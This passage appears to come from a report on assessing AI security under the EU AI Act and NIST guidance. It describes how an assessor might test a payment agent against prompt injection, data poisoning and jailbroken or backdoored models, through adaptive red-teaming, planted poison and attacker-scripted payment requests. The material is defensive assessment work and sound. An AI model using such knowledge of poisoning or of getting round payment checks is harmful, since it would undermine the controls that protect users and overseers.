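Developers who follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply. By October 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published only one such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, after missing two deadlines in 2025. Their cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public comment.

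CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and when in its life a system needs new tests. The draft may change before publication.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST warns that existing mitigations have significant limitations, so a developer who applies all of them still has to show how much risk remains.

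### Evidence an assessor could accept

For the payment agent, an assessor should first ask for the threat model, including what attackers can write, what they know and how often they can try. The main evidence should be an adaptive test of the whole system as customers will use it, carried out by people who did not build it. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results would again rely on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

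The test report should give the number of attempts as well as percentages. In the replay tests of *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation*, a check modelled on CaMeL stopped all 20 attacks, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as 16%. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success, and the claim would cover only attacks like those tested. The report should also give the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

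For poisoning, signed records are not enough. The assessor could also secretly add known poison to a copy of the training data and count how much of it the developer's screening finds. Because this test is static, it can reveal poor screening, but a good result does not prove that the screening is effective.

An assessor can get stronger evidence about limits on payments. They can replace the model with a script that always requests payments to the attacker, and check that the payment system rejects them. They can also inspect the code to confirm that every payment goes through the check and that the agent cannot change the rules. A limit that holds against the script should also hold against a jailbroken or backdoored model, and a model update would not invalidate the result.
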